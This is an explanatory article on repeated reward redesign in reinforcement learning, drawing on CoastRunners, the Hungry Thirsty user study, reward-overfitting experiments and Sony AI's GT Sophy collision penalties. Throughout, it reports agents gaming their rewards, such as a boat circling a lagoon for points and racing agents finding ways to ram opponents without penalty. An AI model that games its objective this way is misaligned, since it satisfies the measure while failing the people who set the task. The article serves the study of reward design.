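# Repeated reward redesign in reinforcement learning

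## How a reward function becomes a series of revisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and video games, control robots and run industrial processes. They write a formula, the reward function, that scores what happens, and the program learns how to behave through training rather than from instructions for each situation. Engineers usually have to revise their first formula because the trained program either scores well without doing the task or hardly learns at all. They then train the program again with the new formula. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that automate this work, calls the practice iterative reward design. It also records a joke name, "graduate student descent", a pun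 on gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

### Policies, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) defines a policy as a map from each state to a set of probabilities over actions. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely and actions that led to low reward less likely.

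Training does not raise the reward of any single step. It raises the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one game, say, or one attempt at a task), usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward a hundred steps ahead keeps about 37% of its weight at γ = 0.99, but less than 0.003% at γ = 0.9, which is negligible in practice.

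A reward function therefore ranks whole courses of behaviour, and the ranking can surprise the person who wrote the function. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, a car that stays parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so it ranks above leaving the car parked. Few people would agree with that ranking, although −50 probably looked like a stiff penalty. A crash would need a return of −90 for the two to rank equally.

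### The boat in the lagoon

The designer nearly always has some measure in mind other than the return, such as whether the car arrived or the robot lifted the cup. This measure is the task score, which papers also call fitness or the task metric. The training procedure does not ensure that the return and the task score agree.

The standard illustration is CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained with this score as its reward, on the assumption that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock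 over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

Behaviour of this kind, which earns high reward without doing what the designer intended, is an exploit. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call it *specification gaming*. They attribute it to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. In the boat example, the algorithm worked correctly, since circling was an excellent policy under the reward function it was given.

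In its post, OpenAI explains one of the best-known reward failures in the field but does not report a second reward function or a retrained boat. It instead proposes research on imitating human players, adding human ratings of the agent's episodes (it thinks a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough), and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It adds that these methods may have shortcomings of their own.

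The following example uses invented numbers, not figures from CoastRunners, to show why circling scores more than racing. Suppose an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A boat that races hits a 10-point target every 20 steps. It crosses the finishing line at step 400, which earns a 500-point bonus and ends the episode. A boat that circles in the lagoon collects 30 points at the end of each 20-step circle.

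| Invented example | Finish the race | Circle in the lagoon |
|---|---|---|
| Return without discounting | 200 + 500 = 700 | 50 × 30 = 1,500 |
| Return at γ = 0.99 | about 53 | about 135 |

A designer would naturally try a larger finishing bonus first. Without discounting, any bonus above 1,300 points makes finishing the better choice. At γ = 0.99, the bonus must exceed about 5,000, because a reward 400 steps away keeps less than 2% of its value, and a longer course would require an even larger bonus. Raising the bonus also leaves the cause in place, since the agent can still score repeatedly from the same targets. If the designer instead rewards each target only once, the lagoon is worth 30 points in total and the agent has no reason to stay there.

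*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a small version of this problem, a boat race on a five-by-five grid, in which researchers can measure both the visible reward and the true return. Each step subtracts 1 point, and entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction adds 3. An agent that repeatedly steps on and off a single arrow tile gains a net point every two moves, while its true return, which the environment records but does not show the agent, stays at zero. An agent trained only on the visible reward finds this exploit without help. The experimenters had to train agents on the true return to get well-behaved boats.

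### Why designers do not simply reward success

If rewarding targets causes the trouble, the designer could reward only finishing the task. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto recommend something close to this in the field's standard textbook, where they write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". But a reward that arrives only on success is sparse, and Booth, Knox and colleagues observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that practitioners rarely use sparse rewards because agents have difficulty learning from them.

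Devidze describes two difficulties. Until the agent receives its first nonzero reward, it has nothing to update its policy from, so it keeps acting more or less at random, possibly for a very long time. And when a reward comes at the end of a long sequence of actions, it is hard to tell which of them led to it.

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is an extreme case. To win, a player must reach the bottom of the dungeon, take an amulet and bring it back to the surface. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that a program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives an agent no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents learned to stay on the early levels and keep killing monsters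 instead of descending.

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. Krakovna and colleagues classify the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward. This is a little loose, since OpenAI used the game's existing score and did not add the targets to help its agent, but the effect is the same. Shaping can change which policy is best. A restricted form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but most hand-made shaping is not potential-based.

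*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which a small change to the reward makes the worst policy optimal. The agent starts in a waiting state with zero reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. It then reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay indefinitely or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the waiting state. Suppose the designer, hoping to encourage progress, changes the reward on the stone from −1 to M/20 per step. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that stays on the stone averages 1 point per step under the designed reward, while one that keeps travelling to the goal averages about 0.2 because it spends nearly all its time waiting. The best policy under the designed reward is therefore to stay on the stone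 forever, which under the true reward averages −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove the general version only for this small environment, but they name two features that they expect to cause the same problem elsewhere. The agent cannot revisit the goal often, and it can revisit some unrewarding stage on the way to the goal any number of times. CoastRunners roughly fits this description, since a boat finishes a race once and the targets keep reappearing. They also discuss a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that fits it. Its designers rewarded it for moving closer to the goal, and it learned to circle the goal indefinitely.

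*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the designer's trade-off between two extremes, a reward that is easy to learn from but poorly matched to the task and one that is well matched but too sparse to learn from. Finding a tolerable point in between usually takes trial and error.

### The reward design problem

The search has a compact mathematical statement. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a system that has a language model write reward functions, take it from work by Satinder Singh and others in 2010, and *MLREF* (2026), a more recent system of the same kind, uses nearly the same form. Let R be a candidate reward function, π_R the policy that a given learning algorithm produces when it trains on R, and F the task score. The designer looks for

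R_best = arg max over R of E[F(π_R)],

that is, the reward function whose trained policy has the highest expected task score. The expectation E is there because training and environments both involve chance, so the same R can yield a better policy on one run than on another.

A reward function R is good if training on it produces an agent that does the task, even if R does not resemble the task score F. Training on a distorted version of F can work better than training on F itself if the agent learns from it more easily. Because π_R also depends on the learning algorithm, changing the algorithm may change which reward is best.

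The practical obstacle is that F applies to policies. In Ma and colleagues' definition, the designer can learn F only by querying it with a policy, which requires training one first, so reading the reward function is not enough. Dharna and colleagues draw the same lesson from CoastRunners. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path seems a sensible way to get it to follow the path, but the agent can get stuck collecting the same items if they reappear. Whether they reappear depends on the environment and is not specified in the reward formula.

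### The loop

In practice, designers work in a loop. They propose a reward function, train an agent on it, and inspect the result by watching the agent or plotting its task score. Then they try to diagnose what went wrong, revise the reward, and train again. Here, a round means one change to the reward function, together with the training and inspection that follow. The first reward function does not count as a round, so the published history of CoastRunners contains no rounds.

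Diagnosis is easy to overlook, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* does not list it as a separate step, but the same disappointing behaviour can have several causes. The reward function may encourage the wrong behaviour. The environment may contain a bug, in which case, as Dharna and colleagues point out, the designer usually has to fix the environment rather than the reward. Or the reward may be sound, but the agent may have stopped improving.

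Designers can correctly diagnose a flaw in a reward function and still have much left to fix. Krakovna and colleagues describe a Lego-stacking task in which the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. They write that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, and that it is easy to miss one such condition. Marklund and colleagues raise the same worry about a hypothetical AI therapist that learns to prolong an early stage of treatment. Its provider would notice and write a fix for that specific problem, but the system might then settle on another intermediate stage, which would need its own fix.

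*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, notes that each round is also slow and costly because it requires training an agent until it stops improving. The designer then sees the behaviour of only one trained policy. Muslimani and colleagues warn that people who judge rewards in this way may tune them to one algorithm or one configuration of the environment, a fault known as reward overfitting. Krakovna and colleagues remark that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one misses, so when a designer sees no exploit, the learner may just have been too weak to find it.

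Nearly everyone seems to design reward functions by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 of them (92%) had designed their most recent reward function this way. An earlier survey of papers on autonomous driving found the same for every paper it covered. Booth and colleagues' sample was small and came from two corporate research divisions and two American universities. But the survey admitted only people who had designed a reward function in the past year, who are the right people to ask, and a result this lopsided would probably hold in a larger sample.

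When asked how they judged their rewards, respondents could tick several options. Eighteen watched the agent after training had ended, 15 plotted some performance measure, and only two scored example trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). Four of the 24 respondents reported no suboptimal behaviour after training, which leaves 20, or 83%, who did not give that answer. Ma and colleagues cite the survey for a claim that 89% of respondents considered their rewards suboptimal, but the closest figure obtainable from the published counts is that 83%.

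Seven respondents had changed the reward to close a loophole they caught the agent using, and thirteen had changed it to help the agent learn further after its performance levelled off too low. Revisions meant to help learning tend to add rewards for intermediate steps, like the ones that kept the boat in its lagoon.

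## How experts revise a reward, observed under controlled conditions

Booth and colleagues observed reward design directly, whereas surveys rely on what designers remember doing. They gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning the same task and an hour each, and asked them to think aloud while they chose a reward function. The task was small enough for the researchers to compute the best policy for any submitted reward, so they could tell a bad reward from an unlucky training run, which engineers on real projects can rarely do.

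### The Hungry Thirsty task

Hungry Thirsty is a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Food sits in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. At each of the 200 steps in an episode, the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step and lasts until the agent drinks at the water. A good agent therefore eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back to the food.

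The task score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking earns nothing in itself.

A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst: hungry and thirsty; hungry but not thirsty; fed but thirsty; fed and not thirsty. In that order, the task score is [0, 0, 1, 1]. This reward is sparse, but every algorithm available in the study could learn from it without reward shaping.

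Satinder Singh and others introduced the task in 2009 and looked for its best reward by exhaustive search. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, they trained an agent under each candidate reward and kept the reward whose agent got the highest task score. The best reward was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. It gives twice as much for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty, which few people would write by hand.

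### Thirty sessions

The 30 participants, from four American research universities, were 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students, 7 advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Each chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), trained at least three agents and submitted a final configuration. Each received $40, plus $10 if the agent the researchers later trained from that configuration ranked in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers cut it to four by four for the other 18.

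Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, revising about three times. Only two kept their first reward. All but one (97%) shaped the reward, although shaping was unnecessary. About half pointed to a specific error at least once before making a change, while others openly guessed. After choosing three of the numbers, one participant said of the last, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

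Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward with value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy from the known rules of the environment, without trial-and-error learning. For all 12 placements of food and water, they compared this policy with the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing in some layouts.

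The smaller grid helped: 10 of 18 rewards passed the harder layouts, compared with 4 of 12 on the large grid, but 8 still failed. Chance also affected the results, because the program chose new positions for the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent. Someone who trained three or four agents might never have seen a hard layout.

The researchers ran value iteration with each participant's own choice of discount factor γ, so the 53% figure reflects that choice as well as the four numbers. Some failures may therefore have come from setting γ too low. The bonus also depended on how well one trained agent performed, so participants had little incentive to make the reward work in every layout. Even so, they had been asked for a reward that worked wherever the food and water were, and most did not produce one.

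### Why the agent stays at the water

One participant, P25, submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] on the small grid. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and deserved the maximum, that being both was worst, and that "being not thirsty is better than being not hungry", which determined the two middle values. Booth and colleagues found that the optimal policy under this sensible-sounding reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which gives a task score of zero.

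A rough calculation, made for illustration and not by the researchers, shows why. It ignores discounting and assumes that thirst always returns on the tenth step after a drink, which is its average delay. The agent can either stay at the water or walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty and walk back. On the small grid, the food is 3 steps from the water in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest.

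| Steps × reward in one cycle | Stay at the water | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, not thirsty (0.3) | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty (1.0) | 0 | 6 × 1.0 = 6.0 | 0 |
| Fed, thirsty (−0.35) | 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Hungry, thirsty (−1.0) | −1.0 | 3 × −1.0 = −3.0 | 9 × −1.0 = −9.0 |
| Total | 2.0 in 11 steps | 3.85 in 14 steps | −6.35 in 20 steps |
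| Average per step | 0.18 | 0.28 | −0.32 |

When the food is far away, the agent walks nine steps to reach it, eats once, and then loses a point per step walking back thirsty. If it stays at the water, it loses almost nothing and earns 0.3 on most steps.

Fixing the delay at ten steps undervalues fetching food, because thirst sometimes takes much longer to return and the agent can eat more. Averaging over the random delay gives a reward of about 0.32 per step for near food and −0.08 for distant food. Staying at the water yields 0.18, or 0.3 if constant drinking prevents thirst altogether. The two strategies are then fairly close in the near layout, but staying is clearly better in the far layout. Fetching the distant food still gives a higher task score, since the agent is fed on roughly 45 of the 200 steps.

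On the same averaged approximation, changing the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.3 to 0 does not fix the problem when food is distant. Staying would average −0.09 per step and fetching about −0.20, because the walk home incurs the same penalty as before. Lowering the reward to −0.34 would make fetching better, at about −0.33 per step against −0.40 for staying. This change would preserve P25's ranking of the four states. The ranking was therefore compatible with the task, and the error was in the sizes of the numbers, which determine how many steps in one state the agent will trade for a step in another.

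### Judging states one at a time

Booth and colleagues coded the transcripts statement by statement and found that 83% of participants, like P25, set their numbers by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would visit a state. The researchers call the common approach myopic and consider it the main cause of the invalid rewards. Training raises the return, so a mildly good state that the agent can stay in indefinitely may outweigh an excellent one that takes effort to reach.

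The same mistake is possible with actions, as with the bicycle agent that circled its goal. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, one of the study's co-authors, reduces the problem to a grid where every move towards a goal square earns 1 point. Each move is scored reasonably, but the agent can gain more points by stepping back and approaching again. A reward of −1 per step until the goal looks harsher but is correct, because maximizing the total minimizes the time taken. Knox asks whether the word "reward" itself harms reward design, which is a fair question because in ordinary speech a reward is given for good conduct.

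Participants who noticed this problem did not always avoid it. P23 explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for that state. This reward passed with food and water in adjacent corners but failed with them in opposite corners, where the agent stays hungry and not thirsty. The approximation used above is consistent with both results. Fetching food yields more reward per step than staying at the water when the food is 3 steps away (0.62 against 0.45), but less when it is 9 steps away (0.39 against 0.45).

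Practitioners also struggle when they only have to recognise a good reward. Muslimani and colleagues took rewards from this study's published data, sometimes rescaled them, and asked 11 practitioners to pick the better of two rewards. Given only the reward functions and some ranked examples of behaviour, the practitioners were right 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance.

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) suggests that rewards may be no harder for people to specify than other kinds of objective. People without AI expertise specified robot tasks either by listing the facts that should hold at the end or by filling in a table of rewards. In the main study, they got 53% of the rewards and 82% of the goals wrong. In two follow-up studies, they did about equally well with both methods. However, the tasks involved no chance, and the agents could not get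 stuck in loops, which is where adding up rewards matters most. The result therefore does little to weaken the diagnosis from Hungry Thirsty.

### Reward overfitting

A reward can encode the task correctly and still suit only one learner. Booth and colleagues define this fault, reward overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data and fails on new data. Call an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment together a learning context. Let D₁ be the contexts in which the designer tested the rewards, D the wider range of contexts that matter, and M(r, D) the expected task score of agents trained on reward r in contexts from D. Then r₁ is overfit to D₁ if some other reward r₂ exists such that

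M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D).

In other words, r₁ wins where the designer looked and loses overall.

To see how easily this can happen, the researchers let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and threw out combinations that plainly could not encode the task, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each for 2,000 episodes using Q-learning, one of the older and simpler algorithms, and added up the task score over all of training so that fast learning counted too. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, repeated the process, and compared the two rankings of the rewards. In a smaller test, they compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, three methods that train neural networks, on 107 rewards participants had written that were valid in the easy layouts.

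The measure of agreement is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| What changed | Rewards ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
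| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN to Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C to Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that if one reward beats another in the first setting, it also beats it in the second about 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

In one extreme case, agents trained with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] were fed for about 94,000 of the 400,000 training steps at γ = 0.8, but for only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99, averaged over 1,000 runs. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was [0, 0, 1, 1], which is the task score itself and which almost every participant had tried to improve on.

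These correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each score is an average of only ten runs, and noise pushes rank correlations towards zero. For example, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the first ten runs, but about 139,000 and 15,000 in 30 further runs, a gap just over half as large. Changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour is optimal, as in the boat race, regardless of how well the agent learns. Some of the disagreement across discount factors therefore comes from a change in the task, so the learning-rate result is clearer evidence of overfitting.

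Outside the gridworld, the best reward weights and hyperparameters still seem to depend on each other, but less strongly. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) varied one reward weight and one hyperparameter at a time, with 100 values of each, in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The best value of one depended more on the other in some pairs than in others. When they tuned weights and hyperparameters together in four environments, the results were significantly better than the baseline in two and competitive in the others.

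### Did the participants overfit?

For the human sessions, the researchers trained standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN on every reward each participant had tried, instead of using the participant's own algorithm and settings. They counted a participant as having overfit if, with any one of the three algorithms, an earlier reward beat the final choice by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit by this measure. In the clearest case, an early attempt by P20, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], scored 138,092 with DDQN. P20 kept revising and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

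This figure deserves less weight than the 53%. The threshold is only four fed steps per 200-step episode, the averages again come from ten noisy runs, and a participant with several discarded rewards and three algorithms had many chances to cross it. The test does show that the last reward in a sequence was often not the best one the designer had already written. Participants typically kept editing even after they had found a reward that encoded the task. The test does not show that people had tuned their rewards to the algorithm they were using, because the researchers had removed that algorithm.

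A designer normally stops revising a reward when the latest agent performs well. In Hungry Thirsty, that could happen while the reward was still wrong for layouts the designer had not seen. A reward could also be right in every layout and still do badly once somebody changed the learning rate. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an experiment of this second kind, in which PPO agents had a reward based on satisfying their needs and an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task. Solving it was still optimal under the reward, so computing the reward's best policy would not have predicted the failure.

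Designers should therefore keep their discarded rewards and retest them when the algorithm changes, which takes only computing time. Booth and colleagues go further and suggest defining the reward twice, once as a statement of the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. A designer could then change the setting freely while judging every agent by the task statement.

### How far the results carry

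The study covers one toy problem, and nearly all its participants were students who had an hour to work on it. Professionals who work on a robot for months get many more rounds of revision and know their environment better. But the students' task was also easier. They had only four numbers to choose, whereas a real reward function may have a dozen terms. Their agents trained in minutes, they had an exact measure of success, and the sparse reward would have worked unchanged.

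There is less evidence from real projects, but it supports the same conclusion. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the survey that found trial-and-error design among driving researchers, examined nine published reward functions. Knox reports that seven of them rank a trip that ends in a crash halfway above leaving the car parked, even though their designers were professional researchers who could take as much time as they wanted.

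A later experiment used a harder task and more experienced people. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward. Five of them worked without a score for how well their weights matched an expert's preferences, and adjusted the weights about 50 times on average. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts, compared with 63% for the six who saw the score. The standard error for the unaided group was also 20 percentage points. With five results between 0 and 100%, an error that large is only possible if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did, despite the repeated adjustments. The participants could not train agents between adjustments, so the adjustments were not full rounds of redesign,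 and five people is a very small sample.

The study's most important limitation for practice is its reliance on an exact task score. Booth and colleagues could call a reward invalid because they had a correct measure to compare it with, and they acknowledge that their method does not carry over to tasks where such a measure is hard to specify. A team that wants a car to drive considerately has no equivalent of counting fed steps, so it could submit a reward like P25's and nobody could prove it wrong.

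## Successive reward repairs in game-playing agents

Sony AI trained an agent called GT Sophy to race cars in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic driving simulator for the PlayStation 4. The agent had to beat the best human players while respecting the etiquette of motor racing. Referees called stewards enforce that etiquette by deciding who deserves a penalty after an incident. GT Sophy could detect that it had touched another car, but not who was to blame, so the team had to approximate the stewards' judgement in the reward function.

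Four copies of GT Sophy raced four leading Japanese players twice in 2021. The humans won 86 points to 70 on 2 July, and GT Sophy won 104 to 52 on 21 October. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) lists each term of the final reward function. Sony AI's posts describe the versions that failed.

### The parts of the reward

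At each step, the reward was a weighted sum of the terms below. The team tuned the weights by hand for each of the three tracks, Seaside, Maggiore and Sarthe. Sarthe was the fastest.

| Term | What it contributed at each step |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while off the course |
| Off-course penalty | Time off the course × speed squared (× speed at Sarthe) |
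| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall × speed squared |
| Tyre-slip penalty | More the further the tyres slid from the direction they pointed (not at Sarthe) |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby rival, minus metres lost |
| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount whenever the car touched another car |
| Rear-end penalty | Squared difference in velocity from any car it hit from behind |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | A further fixed amount for certain kinds of collision (Sarthe only) |

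None of these terms rewards winning. The main term, progress, was enough to teach the agent to drive fast on an empty track. But with other cars present, an agent behind a fast rival learned to follow it, which earned reward for progress without risking a crash. Wurman and colleagues added the passing term, an idea from earlier research, to make overtaking worthwhile.

If the passing term had only rewarded overtaking, the agent could have dropped back and passed the same car repeatedly, rather like the boat in OpenAI's CoastRunners experiment. The team prevented this by making the term symmetric. Losing ten metres to a rival lowers the reward by as much as regaining them raises it, so going back and forth gains nothing, apart from small effects of discounting. The symmetry also gives the agent a reason to block, because its reward falls with every metre a nearby rival gains.

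Several details of the formula look like repairs to stop the agent cutting corners. The agent earns no reward for progress made off the course, the off-course penalty doubles at Sarthe's first and final chicanes (tight sequences of bends), and the passing term switches off there. The paper does not record the order in which the team added these details, but the history of the collision penalties is documented.

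### From timid to aggressive

Sony AI's Gran Turismo agent began test races in March 2021 against a former top player and staff of Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, according to Gran Turismo's project timeline. In the first tests against Polyphony's best racers, the team used the simplest rule for clean driving, which penalized the agent whenever it was involved in a collision. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the resulting agent as sometimes overly cautious, braking near opponents or giving way when they approached.

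The penalty applied even when the other driver caused the collision, so the agent's most reliable way to avoid the penalty was to keep away from other cars. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. Even the milder caution produced by smaller penalties could have been disastrous in a competition, because human drivers might have noticed they could bully the agent off its line.

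The next repair penalised only the collisions that the agent caused. The team considered training a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) to decide who was at fault, but it had too few labelled collisions. It instead wrote rules by hand, drawing on the examples it had and on conversations with stewards. Sony AI does not list the rules or say how many there were, but it reports that under every variation the agent found ways to hit opponents without incurring the penalty.

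A rule of this kind penalises some collisions but not others. A shove can gain ground, which earns reward, so training favours any shove the rule doesn't cover. More precise rules did not solve the problem. Wurman and colleagues write that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

### The week before the July race

The team learned how serious this was just over a week before the July event, when it raced its latest agents against some of Polyphony's best drivers. The agents rammed opponents out of the way and blocked aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The testers said stewards would disqualify the agents from a real event. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) states that the agent was hitting opponents "on purpose", which is fair if it means that the agent had learned to earn reward by colliding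 and was not making driving errors.

In the remaining week, the team changed the reward, trained new agents and tested them. There was little room for a second attempt, since Wurman and colleagues put the training time for racing in traffic at 7 to 12 days. The new collision penalty, which the team also used in October, had three parts:

P = w₁C + w₂ Σ‖v − vᵢ‖² + w₃U

C is 1 whenever the agent touches another car, regardless of fault. The sum covers every car ahead that the agent runs into, where v is the agent's velocity and vᵢ is the other car's. Because the difference is squared, hitting a car at a relative speed of 50 km/h is penalized 25 times as much as hitting it at 10 km/h. U is 1 if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides with one in a curve, unless the other car ran into it from behind. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the size of each penalty. Only Sarthe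 used the last term. There, a larger penalty for every collision had made the agent very timid.

The U term is still a hand-written rule for assigning blame, and it may well have gaps. But a collision that the rule misses now carries a penalty of w₁ instead of none. The team could therefore penalize clear misconduct heavily while keeping the penalty for unavoidable contact small.

This does not fully explain why the agent stayed competitive, given that a penalty for every collision had made it timid in the spring. A simplified calculation with invented numbers suggests one reason. Suppose a clean pass is worth 10 points, a deliberate shove is worth 20, every contact carries a penalty of c points, and a driver who attempts a clean pass accidentally touches the other car with probability p. Shoving is worthwhile only while c is below 20, and attempting a clean pass only while c is below 10/p.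 For a clumsy driver with p = 0.6, the limit for passing is about 17, so any penalty large enough to discourage shoving also discourages passing. With p = 0.1, the limit is 100, so any penalty between 20 and 100 discourages shoving but not passing.

Sony AI attributes the change to better driving near other cars and better training opponents. Since the first tests, a larger network, a better learning algorithm, more varied training situations and a more useful description of nearby cars had all made the agent more competent. The blanket penalty that the team had abandoned now worked, at a smaller size and with two additions. Booth and colleagues measured the same dependence in their gridworld, where how well a reward worked depended on the learner.

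The July agents avoided disqualification but received two collision penalties and a warning, while the humans received one penalty. Later experiments give stronger evidence that the repair mattered. Wurman and colleagues retrained the October agent without the any-collision penalty, then with no collision penalties at all, and raced both versions at Sarthe. The agents became notably more aggressive with fewer penalties, and test drivers and stewards judged both versions much too unsportsmanlike.

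### The 111 days between the two races

GT Sophy lost the July event at Sarthe, where points counted double. The finishing positions imply the following scores, with GT Sophy's points first.

| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore together | 40–38 | 54–24 |
| Sarthe | 30–48 | 50–28 |
| Total | 70–86 | 104–52 |

Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat to three faults. Each July agent combined two policies, a fast one for driving alone and a more cautious one for traffic. One car spun off the track when its agent switched to the cautious policy mid-turn, at a speed that policy could not handle. The team replaced the pair with a single policy in a network of four layers instead of two, and rebalanced the training situations so that the policy learned to drive both alone and in traffic.

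The agents also drove too slowly when a rival was well ahead. They had rarely met that situation in training and relied on a crude signal that some car was within 75 metres, instead of the car's exact distance and speed. The team removed the signal, added training situations with cars 30 to 70 metres ahead, and wrote a test for needless slowing.

On the final lap, one agent overtook the human driver Tomoaki Yamanaka, then braked and let him back past. Sony AI attributes this to training opponents that could not catch up once they fell behind, which gave the agent little practice at being overtaken. The team trained stronger, well-behaved opponents and added a test for timidity. But agents in the early tests had also braked when passed, and the team had attributed that partly to the penalty for every collision. It had restored that penalty just before the July race. The published accounts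 include no test of whether the restored penalty contributed to the braking on the final lap.

The post mentions no reward change during the 111 days. It credits the win to the network, the description of nearby cars, the training situations, the opponents and the tests used to choose agents. Wurman and colleagues do mention unspecified "small modifications to some features and rewards". They also changed how many steps of actual reward the learning algorithm used before relying on an estimate of the rest. Nobody has published a comparison of the July and October rewards with everything else held equal, so the share of the improvement due to the reward is unknown, though it was probably small.

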